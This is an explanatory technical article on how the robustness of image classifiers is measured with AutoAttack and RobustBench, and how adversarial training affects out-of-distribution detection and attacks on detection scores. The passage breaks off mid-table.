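All versions need the network to return logits, but it's easy to pass them probabilities by mistake. AutoAttack would then compute DLR from the softmax probabilities, which are 1, 0, 0 and 0 for logits (500, 300, 100, 0). The loss is −1 and small changes to the image don't change it, so the gradient vanishes, which is the problem DLR was designed to avoid.

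## Why robust accuracy is reported under AutoAttack, and when to doubt it

Researchers settled on AutoAttack because it gave lower accuracies under attack than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers that Croce and Hein tested when they introduced it in 2020. The classifiers came from recent papers at the main machine learning and computer vision conferences. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight.

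The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% as published. They had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps, plus the 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

The errors also put defences in the wrong order. In the published figures, Zhang and Xu's CIFAR-10 network was the most robust in the comparison, at 68.7%, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and Xu's network drops to 36.45%, below Mądry and colleagues' at 44.04%. The most robust network is then one by Carmon and colleagues, at 59.53%.

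One attack from the ensemble was enough for most of these corrections. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 45 of the 49 classifiers, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did so for only 21. Some of the smaller differences may have arisen because a few papers had tested only part of the test set, or because Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks from the released code, but these causes can't plausibly explain a gap of 30 points. Croce and Hein also checked nine published results for classifiers with a random component, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy for all nine, seven of them by more than 10 points.

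### What a fixed test buys and what it costs

Developers who test their own defence choose the attack, and they have little incentive to keep looking for a stronger one. Croce and Hein found poor evaluations even in papers that had tried to follow published guidelines. They blamed the lack of an attack that worked reliably without tuning. AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks with the same settings for everyone, so developers don't choose the attack and readers can compare results from different papers.

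A PGD figure is much harder to interpret, because you can't tell from it alone how far it is above the accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their networks with 40 PGD steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which tends to give an accuracy only about one point above AutoAttack's. But in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with a fast form of adversarial training averaged 51.31% accuracy under 50 PGD steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack, nearly nine points lower.

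AutoAttack is still the usual choice in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings and diverse attacks. It is less useful for comparing networks without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy.

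Results are comparable only if everyone runs AutoAttack unchanged, and some papers cut parts of it to save computing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests a fixed quarter of the CIFAR images, and its figures are about half a point above the leaderboard's. This hardly matters for comparisons within the paper, because every network gets the same treatment, but comparisons with other papers are riskier. At an accuracy of 70%, drawing 2,500 of the 10,000 test images at random typically shifts the result by about 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

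The main drawback of a fixed test is that developers can fit their defences to it, even unintentionally. Suppose a researcher tries twenty variants of a defence and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. That variant may be more robust than the rest, or it may just happen to withstand AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and explicitly didn't claim that it was the ultimate attack.

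### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench leaderboard tries to keep AutoAttack reliable by limiting which networks it accepts. Croce and colleagues set three conditions, which exclude defences that often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust:

- **Gradients must generally be nonzero.** If a network first rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Gradient attacks then fail, and attacks that don't use gradients are usually weaker.
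- **The output must be deterministic.** A network with a random component can give the same image different labels on different runs, which changes what robust accuracy means. The randomness also makes gradients noisy, and averaging them doesn't always fix this.
- **There must be no optimisation loop at inference.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for every image before they classify it. Computing gradients through all the steps of that loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

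Attackers can often get around such defences, but only by designing an attack for each one. The rules also exclude some legitimate work, since some robustness certificates are based on randomisation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. They accepted this to keep the evaluation reliable, and intend to lift the conditions if someone finds a standard test that works for these defences.

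Developers also have to make a paper public and share the trained network, so that the RobustBench team can run AutoAttack independently. Released code is often not enough for an independent test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 defence papers with public code and could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing documentation.

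For each network, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and a "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. Both are upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, so the lower figure is always the better estimate, and the leaderboard ranks networks by it.

### When AutoAttack's figure is too high

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieved. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it should normally find fewer adversarial examples than attacks that follow the gradients. If it finds more, the gradients are probably misleading, and a better attack might lower robust accuracy further.

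Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the network by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks. When they ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. The published figure was 52.4%, so AutoAttack's result was still low enough to show that it was inflated.

The warning doesn't catch every overestimate. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes a trained robust network and adds an operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Adding it to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the figure given earlier for the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison. But the best known estimate for the network with MeanSparse is only 73.10%, obtained by running Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation.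 This technique leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth one when computing gradients.

Another case is a network that adds a Neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when attackers also tested it on adversarial images they had made with Auto-PGD against the original network.

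The table compares each extended network with the one it was built on, using figures from the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All accuracies are in percent, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Original network | Dataset | Addition | Original, best known | Extended, AutoAttack | Extended, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
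| Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In every row, the addition seems to help under AutoAttack, yet the best-known robust accuracy is lower than the original network's. The comparison may be a little unfair, because attackers have more reason to design a special attack against an unusual component. RobustBench marks the Neural ODE entry and the network by Xiao and colleagues as potentially unreliable, but none of the MeanSparse entries. The warning depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient attacks, so it can't reveal images that all four attacks miss.

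### Standard and adaptive attacks

The attacks that lowered those figures are adaptive, meaning that someone studied how the defence works and designed an attack against it. Tramèr and colleagues made the case for adaptive attacks in 2020 by breaking thirteen published defences. Several of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, so even a sincere attempt by the developers may miss a defence's weaknesses. According to Carlini and colleagues, later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. If defences keep failing in new ways, a fixed set of attacks can't establish that a new defence works.

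RobustBench replies that adaptive evaluations are very useful but time-consuming, and can't be standardised because each is specific to one defence. Its maintainers argue that standard attacks are mostly accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of networks it accepts. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied entirely on outsiders to test them, but it received too few evaluations to give a full picture of the field. For these reasons, RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and invites adaptive attacks as a complement, with the "best known" column for their results.

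The leaderboard's numbers mostly support this compromise. Of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ list, 83 have the same accuracy in both columns, and only four differ by more than a point. All four have an unusual component. Two use MeanSparse, one has the Neural ODE block, and one is the network by Xiao and colleagues. For an adversarially trained network made of standard parts, AutoAttack's figure is probably close to what a stronger attack would give. A network with a new kind of layer or processing step should be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone trusts its score. Matching columns are weak evidence on their own, though, because they also match when nobody has tried another attack.

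There would be less dispute over AutoAttack results if adaptive attacks took little work to develop. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could develop them automatically, by giving an agent a paper and its code and asking for images that defeat the defence. In March 2025, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the 51 original research implementations. The best agent on the research implementations broke 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

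### The current leaders and the ceiling set by people

A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71% robust accuracy under both AutoAttack and the strongest known attack. The MeanSparse version of that network is second, and the list has no entries from after 2024. For ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a Swin-L transformer trained with MIMIR is first in the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. It reaches 59.68% and comes from a December 2023 paper. Another Swin-L, by Liu and colleagues from February 2023, is second at 59.56%.

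These figures look low next to the same networks' clean accuracies, 93.68% for the CIFAR-10 leader and 78.62% for the ImageNet one. Part of the gap may be impossible to close. The standard budgets are supposed to be too small to change an image's true label, and Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals. On average, they got about 64% of the altered images right, about 25 points lower than for the originals.

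Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one labeller with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, so the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show. The rest had no clearly recognisable object. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

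If people would correctly label every altered image the network got right, human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. That's close to the plateau the same researchers predicted from how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. They estimated that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while training their best network took somewhat more than $10^{21}$.

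The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network, so images designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. Still, if 727 of the 10,000 test images have a version inside the ball that people no longer recognise, a classifier that always agreed with people would reach a robust accuracy of at most about 93%. To score higher, a network would have to keep giving the original label to some images that people no longer recognise.

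### Cost and redundant attacks

The four attacks take a lot of computing. In their 2025 ablation, Melis and colleagues also timed each stage on one graphics processor. The table gives the running times and the percentage of the 1,000 images that each network misclassified at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The first three networks had ordinary adversarial training, and the last uses the method of Xiao and colleagues, which masks gradients.

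| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Adding Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Adding FAB | Adding Square Attack | Minutes, first two attacks | Minutes, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 9 | 41 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 2 | 9 |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 40.3 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 23 | 101 |
| Sparse ResNet-18 | 64.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 86.5 | 3 | 11 |

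On the three ordinary robust networks, FAB and Square Attack together broke only one more image, but they more than quadrupled the running time on two networks and nearly quadrupled it on the third. At this rate, the full 10,000-image test would take about 17 hours for the transformer, compared with under four for the two Auto-PGD attacks alone. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, FAB and Square Attack broke no additional images on these networks. Melis and colleagues also turned random starting points and gradient averaging on and off, which mostly changed the result on the ordinary networks by 0.1 points or less, in no consistent direction.

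These results cover only four networks and one dataset, so they don't prove that FAB is never useful. Square Attack is clearly useful, and leaving it out to save time also removes AutoAttack's warning about misleading gradients. Running Square Attack on a few hundred images would be a reasonable compromise, since a gap as large as the one on the last network would still show up.

Some researchers have looked for less computationally intensive attacks instead of a shorter sequence. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions one, the Minimum-Margin Attack, which aims to give reliable estimates with much less computation.

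### What the number leaves out

A robust accuracy figure, even if exact, covers only one norm and one budget. A network trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes may do badly against an attacker who concentrates the change on a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) introduces a testing framework and uses it to attack ten networks from the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms as well as $\ell_\infty$. One of its main claims is that testing several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing a single norm misses. Croce and colleagues list attacks under several norms, and attacks that change only a few pixels or a small patch, as candidates for future leaderboards.

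Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows, but it may fall faster for one network than for another. If one network had 70% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255 while another had 65% and 50%, the better choice would depend on the attacker's budget. *Margin-Drop Coordinates* studies how such comparisons change with the budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

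Average robust accuracy can also hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found large differences in robust accuracy between the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with deer particularly vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Natural changes to images, such as fog or blur, are a separate problem because they alter pixels far more than the budget allows and no attacker chooses them. In an example included with the RobustBench software, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly under heavy simulated fog, while three $\ell_\infty$-robust networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for robust networks, though. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, the ordinary network gets 73.46%, while a robust network by Rebuffi and colleagues gets 82.82%, and the version trained for $\ell_2$ robustness gets 88.23%. The best network designed for corruptions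 reaches 92.78%. Networks with higher robust accuracy also tend to be more accurate on new photographs from other sources, as long as the photographs show the same ten classes.

AutoAttack cannot test a network on images from classes it wasn't trained on. An attack succeeds when the network's prediction differs from the image's correct label, but every label a CIFAR-10 network can give a picture of an apple is already wrong. The network should instead report low confidence on such images, and Croce and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$-robust networks are generally worse than ordinary ones at separating them from images of familiar classes.

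## What robust training does to OOD detection on unaltered images

Post-hoc detection can turn almost any finished classifier into an OOD detector without retraining it. A formula turns some of the numbers the network normally computes for an image into a detection score. The weights don't change, so clean and robust accuracy stay the same. The same formula can be used with both an ordinary network and a robust one.

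Many post-hoc scores use only the logits or the softmax probabilities. Others use the network's features, the outputs of the layer just before the logits. KNN, for example, measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images. GRAM also uses statistics from earlier layers.

### The energy and GEN scores

The maximum softmax probability ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

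$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, normally 1. The energy is the negative of this score, so familiar images should have low energy. At $T=1$, the score is between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

Liu, Lochman and Zach, in *GEN* (2023), start from the probabilities instead. Their generalized entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a software tutorial, gives the formula, which needs a minus sign if higher scores are to mean more familiar images:

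$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat p_{(j)}^{\,\gamma}\left(1-\hat p_{(j)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The sum covers the $M$ largest probabilities, and the recommended $\gamma$ is 0.1. Leaving out the smallest probabilities makes the score less sensitive to small variations.

For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the energy score is $\log(148.4 + 20.1 + 2.7 + 1)$, or 5.15. The probabilities are 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, and their GEN terms are 0.808, 0.797, 0.659 and 0.597, so the GEN score is −2.86. The least likely class contributes almost three quarters as much as the most likely one, because raising small values to the power 0.1 makes them much larger.

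| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | GEN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.862 | 5.15 | −2.86 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.862 | 15.15 | −2.86 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.250 | 3.39 | −3.38 |

Adding 10 to every logit changes the energy score but not the maximum probability. Liu and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the overall logit level the energy score's main advantage. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They argue that training raises the correct logit of familiar images and therefore their energy score. This argument is incomplete because cross-entropy doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so the loss alone doesn't determine the overall level.

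*Position*, a critique of OOD detection methods, argues that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to identify unfamiliar images. This objection applies to all these scores. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. Nothing in its training penalised that, so only testing can show whether a score works.

### Near and far test sets

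The choice of unfamiliar images can matter more than the choice of score. OpenOOD's near group for CIFAR-10 includes CIFAR-100, where classes such as buses and wolves look a lot like CIFAR-10's trucks and dogs. Its far group includes SVHN (house numbers) and Textures.

Researchers don't always agree on which datasets are near-OOD. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) lists the test sets that the developers of 16 detectors used. For networks trained on ImageNet, the developers of NNGuide count the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist as near, while the developers of SCALE count them as far. A near-OOD result therefore means little unless the datasets are named.

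An average over several sets can hide opposite results. Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with the maximum softmax probability on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network:

| OOD images | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, energy score |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 0.914 | 0.942 |
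| Textures | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The energy score has the better average because four of the six sets show scenes, two of them from the same collection. It does worse than the softmax score on Textures and SVHN, and with one set of each kind, the softmax score would have had the better average. But the energy score had the lower FPR95 on all six sets.

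Pooling all OOD images into one test set has a similar effect. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each set. If a detector gets 0.80 on 10,000 near images and 0.98 on 30,000 far ones, its pooled AUROC is 0.935, well above its result on near images. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) criticizes two earlier benchmarks of detection under attack for this. They pooled several datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, and so got better results than they would have by testing CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 alone.

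### When training outliers overlap with test outliers

Outlier exposure and related methods retrain the network using an auxiliary set of OOD images, and can achieve very high AUROC. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give auxiliary images low energy scores, which raised its average AUROC from 0.919 to 0.989. Fine-tuning with outlier exposure gave 0.983.

Such results are too optimistic if the auxiliary images resemble the test outliers. If a network has learned to reject pictures of apples, testing it on more apples measures how well it recognises a kind of image it has already seen. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.99 on kinds of outliers it trained on and 0.85 on new kinds. If 60% of the test outliers are of familiar kinds, the measured AUROC is 0.934, well above the 0.85 for new kinds.

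The auxiliary set in these experiments was 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web. Liu and colleagues removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which was essential because both datasets are subsets of this collection. But this doesn't remove other pictures of the same things, and the collection may well contain scenes and textures like those in the test sets. Part of the improvement from 0.919 to 0.989 could come from this overlap. Comparisons of post-hoc scores on networks trained without outliers avoid the problem.

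### Robust networks on the same tests

Croce and colleagues made such a comparison with the networks in RobustBench, which then included 39 $\ell_\infty$-robust and 17 $\ell_2$-robust CIFAR-10 models. They used the maximum softmax probability as the score and CIFAR-100, SVHN and Textures as the OOD sets. The $\ell_\infty$-robust networks generally had a lower AUROC than an ordinary one. Extra training data can improve detection in ordinary networks, but it didn't help the $\ell_\infty$-robust ones similarly.

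The $\ell_2$-robust networks detected OOD images about as well as the ordinary one. Augustin and colleagues' network did better, but they had trained it explicitly for OOD detection as well as robust accuracy. In their own comparison, plain adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ norm lowered AUROC, so an $\ell_2$ model isn't guaranteed to match an ordinary network.

The strength of the training probably matters more than the norm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) tested eight ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with different $\ell_2$ budgets. Detection hardly changed at small budgets but became much worse at large ones.

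*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) has the most detailed data on this. It compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, that differ only in their training on ImageNet. Each was tested with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets. The table shows some of the adversarially trained networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and datasets, from the paper's supplement. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are presumably in units of 1/255. The last column is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

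| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Average AUROC | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 76.19 | 0.891 | 3.62 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 73.22 | 0.875 | 1.58 |
| $\ell_2$, 1 | 70.50 | 0.860 | 3.35 |
| $\ell_2$, 3 | 62.86 | 0.799 | 9.06 |
| $\ell_2$, 5 | 56.15 | 0.745 | 12.65 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 | 73.75 | 0.873 | 1.23 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2 | 69.13 | 0.834 | 4.80 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4 | 63.94 | 0.803 | 8.92 |
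| $\ell_\infty$, 8 | 54.55 | 0.706 | 13.28 |

Detection gets worse under both norms as the budget grows. Networks that lost similar amounts of accuracy also lost similar amounts of AUROC, regardless of the training norm. For example, the $\ell_2$ network with a budget of 3 and the $\ell_\infty$ network with a budget of 4 differ by about one percentage point in accuracy and 0.004 in AUROC.

This may explain RobustBench's results on CIFAR-10. At the standard budgets, $\ell_2$ training reduces accuracy much less than $\ell_\infty$ training does. The best $\ell_2$ network in Croce and colleagues' analysis even had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network (95.74% against 94.78%), while all the highly robust $\ell_\infty$ networks were noticeably less accurate. The apparent advantage of the $\ell_2$ norm may therefore come from its milder budget.

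### Is low confidence to blame?

Robust networks tend to be underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. Croce and colleagues found an average calibration error of 21% for the $\ell_\infty$ networks, against 4% for the ordinary network, and as much as 70% for one network by Pang and colleagues. If a robust network gives low probabilities even to familiar images, unfamiliar images would plausibly be harder to tell apart from them.

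The usual correction is to divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1, which makes the network more confident, worked best for most of the $\ell_\infty$ networks. This scaling reduced the gap in calibration error but did not eliminate it. Its effect on AUROC depends on the score, because AUROC changes only if the score ranks some pair of images differently after scaling.

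The largest logit, which some detectors use directly as the score, always keeps its order, since the correction divides every image's logits by the same number. The maximum softmax probability equals

$$\max_k \hat p_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k} e^{-(f_{\max}(x) - f_k(x))/T}}$$

With two classes, this depends only on the gap between the two logits. The image with the larger gap has the higher score at every temperature, so AUROC can't change. With more classes, it can. In this example, image A has one close rival to its top class and image B has three more distant ones:

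| Image | Logits | Maximum probability, $T=1$ | Maximum probability, $T=0.5$ | Energy score, $T=1$ | Energy score, $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 10.31 | 10.06 |
| B | 10, 8, 8, 8 | 0.711 | 0.948 | 10.34 | 10.03 |

The maximum probability ranks A first at a temperature of 1 and B first at 0.5. The energy score also swaps them, but in the opposite direction. The closest rival class matters more at a low temperature, while all the other classes count at a high one. GEN can change the order too, but with all four classes and $\gamma = 0.1$ it still ranks A first at 0.5 and puts B first only at a much lower temperature, such as 0.05. At a very low temperature, many maximum probabilities round to exactly 1, and the resulting ties make detection worse.

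So a temperature change can alter AUROC, but low confidence alone doesn't lower it. If robust training only narrowed the range of scores without reordering them, AUROC would not change.

Low confidence also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Most of the $\ell_2$-robust networks on RobustBench are underconfident too, yet they detect unfamiliar images about as well as the ordinary network. In Krumpl and colleagues' data, mild adversarial training improved calibration but made detection slightly worse. The $\ell_\infty$ network with a budget of 0.5 has a calibration error of 1.23%, about a third of the baseline's, but its AUROC is 0.018 lower. Krumpl and colleagues also tested a detector that corrects the temperature before taking the maximum probability, and it ranked among the weaker methods on average over the 56 networks.

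### Is low accuracy to blame?

Robust networks are usually less accurate, which could explain why they are worse at OOD detection. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 a significant correlation between a classifier's accuracy on familiar classes and its ability to detect images from unfamiliar ones.

One way it could work is through misclassified images. A network is often unsure about familiar images that it gets wrong, so a confidence score may confuse them with OOD images. If $a$ is the network's accuracy, its AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

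$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first part compares OOD images only with familiar images that the network labels correctly, and the second only with those it labels incorrectly. For the maximum softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues found averages of 0.907 and 0.677. If these values stayed fixed, a drop in accuracy from 76.19% to 54.55%, as in the most strongly trained $\ell_\infty$ network, would lower AUROC by about 0.05. Averaged over all 21 detectors, the two values differ by only about 0.10, so the expected drop is about 0.02. The measured drop was 0.18. The increase in misclassified images therefore explains only a small part of the decline, and most of it must come from worse separation within the two groups.

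A second check is to compare robust networks with networks that lost accuracy for other reasons. One of the 56 networks was trained on stylised images, whose misleading textures were meant to make it rely on shapes. Its accuracy was 60.22% and its AUROC was 0.847. The $\ell_2$-robust network with a budget of 3 was more accurate, at 62.86%, but had a lower AUROC of 0.799. This is a single pair of networks, but it suggests that strong adversarial training harms detection more than the loss of accuracy would predict.

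Krumpl and colleagues point to compressed logit margins in the adversarially trained networks. This would fit their finding that, as accuracy fell below the baseline, detection worsened much faster with confidence scores such as the maximum softmax probability and GEN than with distance-based scores such as KNN. Compression alone can't explain a lower AUROC, for the same reason that low confidence can't. It would have to affect familiar images more than unfamiliar ones, so that the two groups' scores overlap more.

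Distance-based scores may therefore be a better choice for robust networks, but the evidence is mixed. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, the maximum softmax probability was almost the best method on the robust networks tested.

### Newer training methods and detectors

In the 2026 study, higher accuracy went with better detection only among networks no more accurate than the baseline. Up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, and over all networks it was close to zero. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with a recipe from the TorchVision software library, labelled 80.92% of images correctly. Its AUROC was 0.743, about the same as that of the $\ell_2$-robust network with a budget of 5, which had an accuracy of 56.15%.

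That recipe includes MixUp and CutMix, which train a network on blends of two images, and label smoothing, which discourages it from giving any class a probability near 1. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods compress the features and make the largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. With the largest logit as the score, FPR95 was 30.62% for the baseline, 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with the full recipe. The study used OpenOOD's software, so these figures may follow the second definition of FPR95. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) also traced the decline in TorchVision networks to their largest logits, and improved detection by correcting the problematic augmentations.

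High accuracy doesn't always have this cost. Another modern recipe reached 79.86% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.867.

Some recent detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, adjust unusually large features in ways that suit ordinary training, and they lost much of their advantage on the most accurate networks. GEN and GRAM hardly declined on those networks. GRAM was also almost unaffected by misclassification, with an average AUROC of 0.897 for both correctly and incorrectly classified images. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the network (10%) and the detector (7%) did separately. The type of OOD dataset accounted for 34%.

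The study therefore confirms, with many newer scores, that strong adversarial training makes detection worse. It is less informative about newer robust networks, because its main results are all for ResNet-50, with only a preliminary check on vision transformers, and its adversarially trained networks come from work published in 2020. The current RobustBench leaders are larger networks, many trained on far more data, so their OOD detection has to be measured directly, with more than one score and separate results for near and far images.

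## How an attacker defeats a detection score

All the detection results so far are for unaltered images. But a detection score comes from the same network as the label, so an attacker who can change one can usually change the other. PGD works much as before, except that it follows the gradient of the detection score instead of the classification loss.

### Two directions of attack

An OOD→ID attack alters an unfamiliar image so that the detector accepts it. An ID→OOD attack alters a familiar image so that the detector rejects it. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define both formally. With higher scores meaning more familiar, the attacker looks for

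$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} S(x_{\text{out}}+\delta) \quad (\text{OOD}\to\text{ID}), \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} S(x_{\text{in}}+\delta) \quad (\text{ID}\to\text{OOD})$$

The OOD→ID attack succeeds if the score reaches the threshold $\tau$, and the ID→OOD attack succeeds if the score falls below $\tau$. Neither outcome depends on the label, so a detector can reject a familiar image that the network still labels correctly.

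Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a self-driving car that slows down when its detector flags something unusual. An OOD→ID attack could make dense fog or heavy snow pass for normal conditions, so the car would keep its speed. An ID→OOD attack could make a clear road look hazardous, so the car would brake or change its route for no reason. They also consider what they call a more speculative case, in which an attacker does both and could make the detector's output nearly meaningless.

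Training a classifier against attacks on familiar inputs doesn't protect it against attacks on outliers, or vice versa. Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed this with small networks that classified points on a plane, with two square regions as the familiar classes and two more as outliers. Adversarial training on the familiar points kept their labels and detection results stable, but slightly moved outliers could still get past the detector. Training on attacked outliers protected against this but left the familiar points vulnerable, and only the network trained on both kinds of attack resisted both.

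### Worst-case AUROC

Raising an OOD score can only reduce the number of correctly ordered pairs, and so can lowering an ID score. The attacker alters each image separately, and the change that is worst for one of an image's pairs is also worst for all the others. The lowest possible AUROC therefore comes from replacing every OOD score with its maximum over the ball and every ID score with its minimum:

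$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wc}} = P\left(\underline{S}(x_{\text{in}}) > \overline{S}(x_{\text{out}})\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\left(\underline{S}(x_{\text{in}}) = \overline{S}(x_{\text{out}})\right)$$

where $\underline{S}(x)$ is the minimum of $S(x+\delta)$ over the ball and $\overline{S}(x)$ is the maximum. If the attacker can alter only one kind of image, the other kind keeps its original scores.

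The earlier example had ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and OOD scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose an attacker can raise the OOD scores to 0.95 and 0.85 and lower the ID scores to 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Attack | ID scores | OOD scores | Correct pairs | AUROC |
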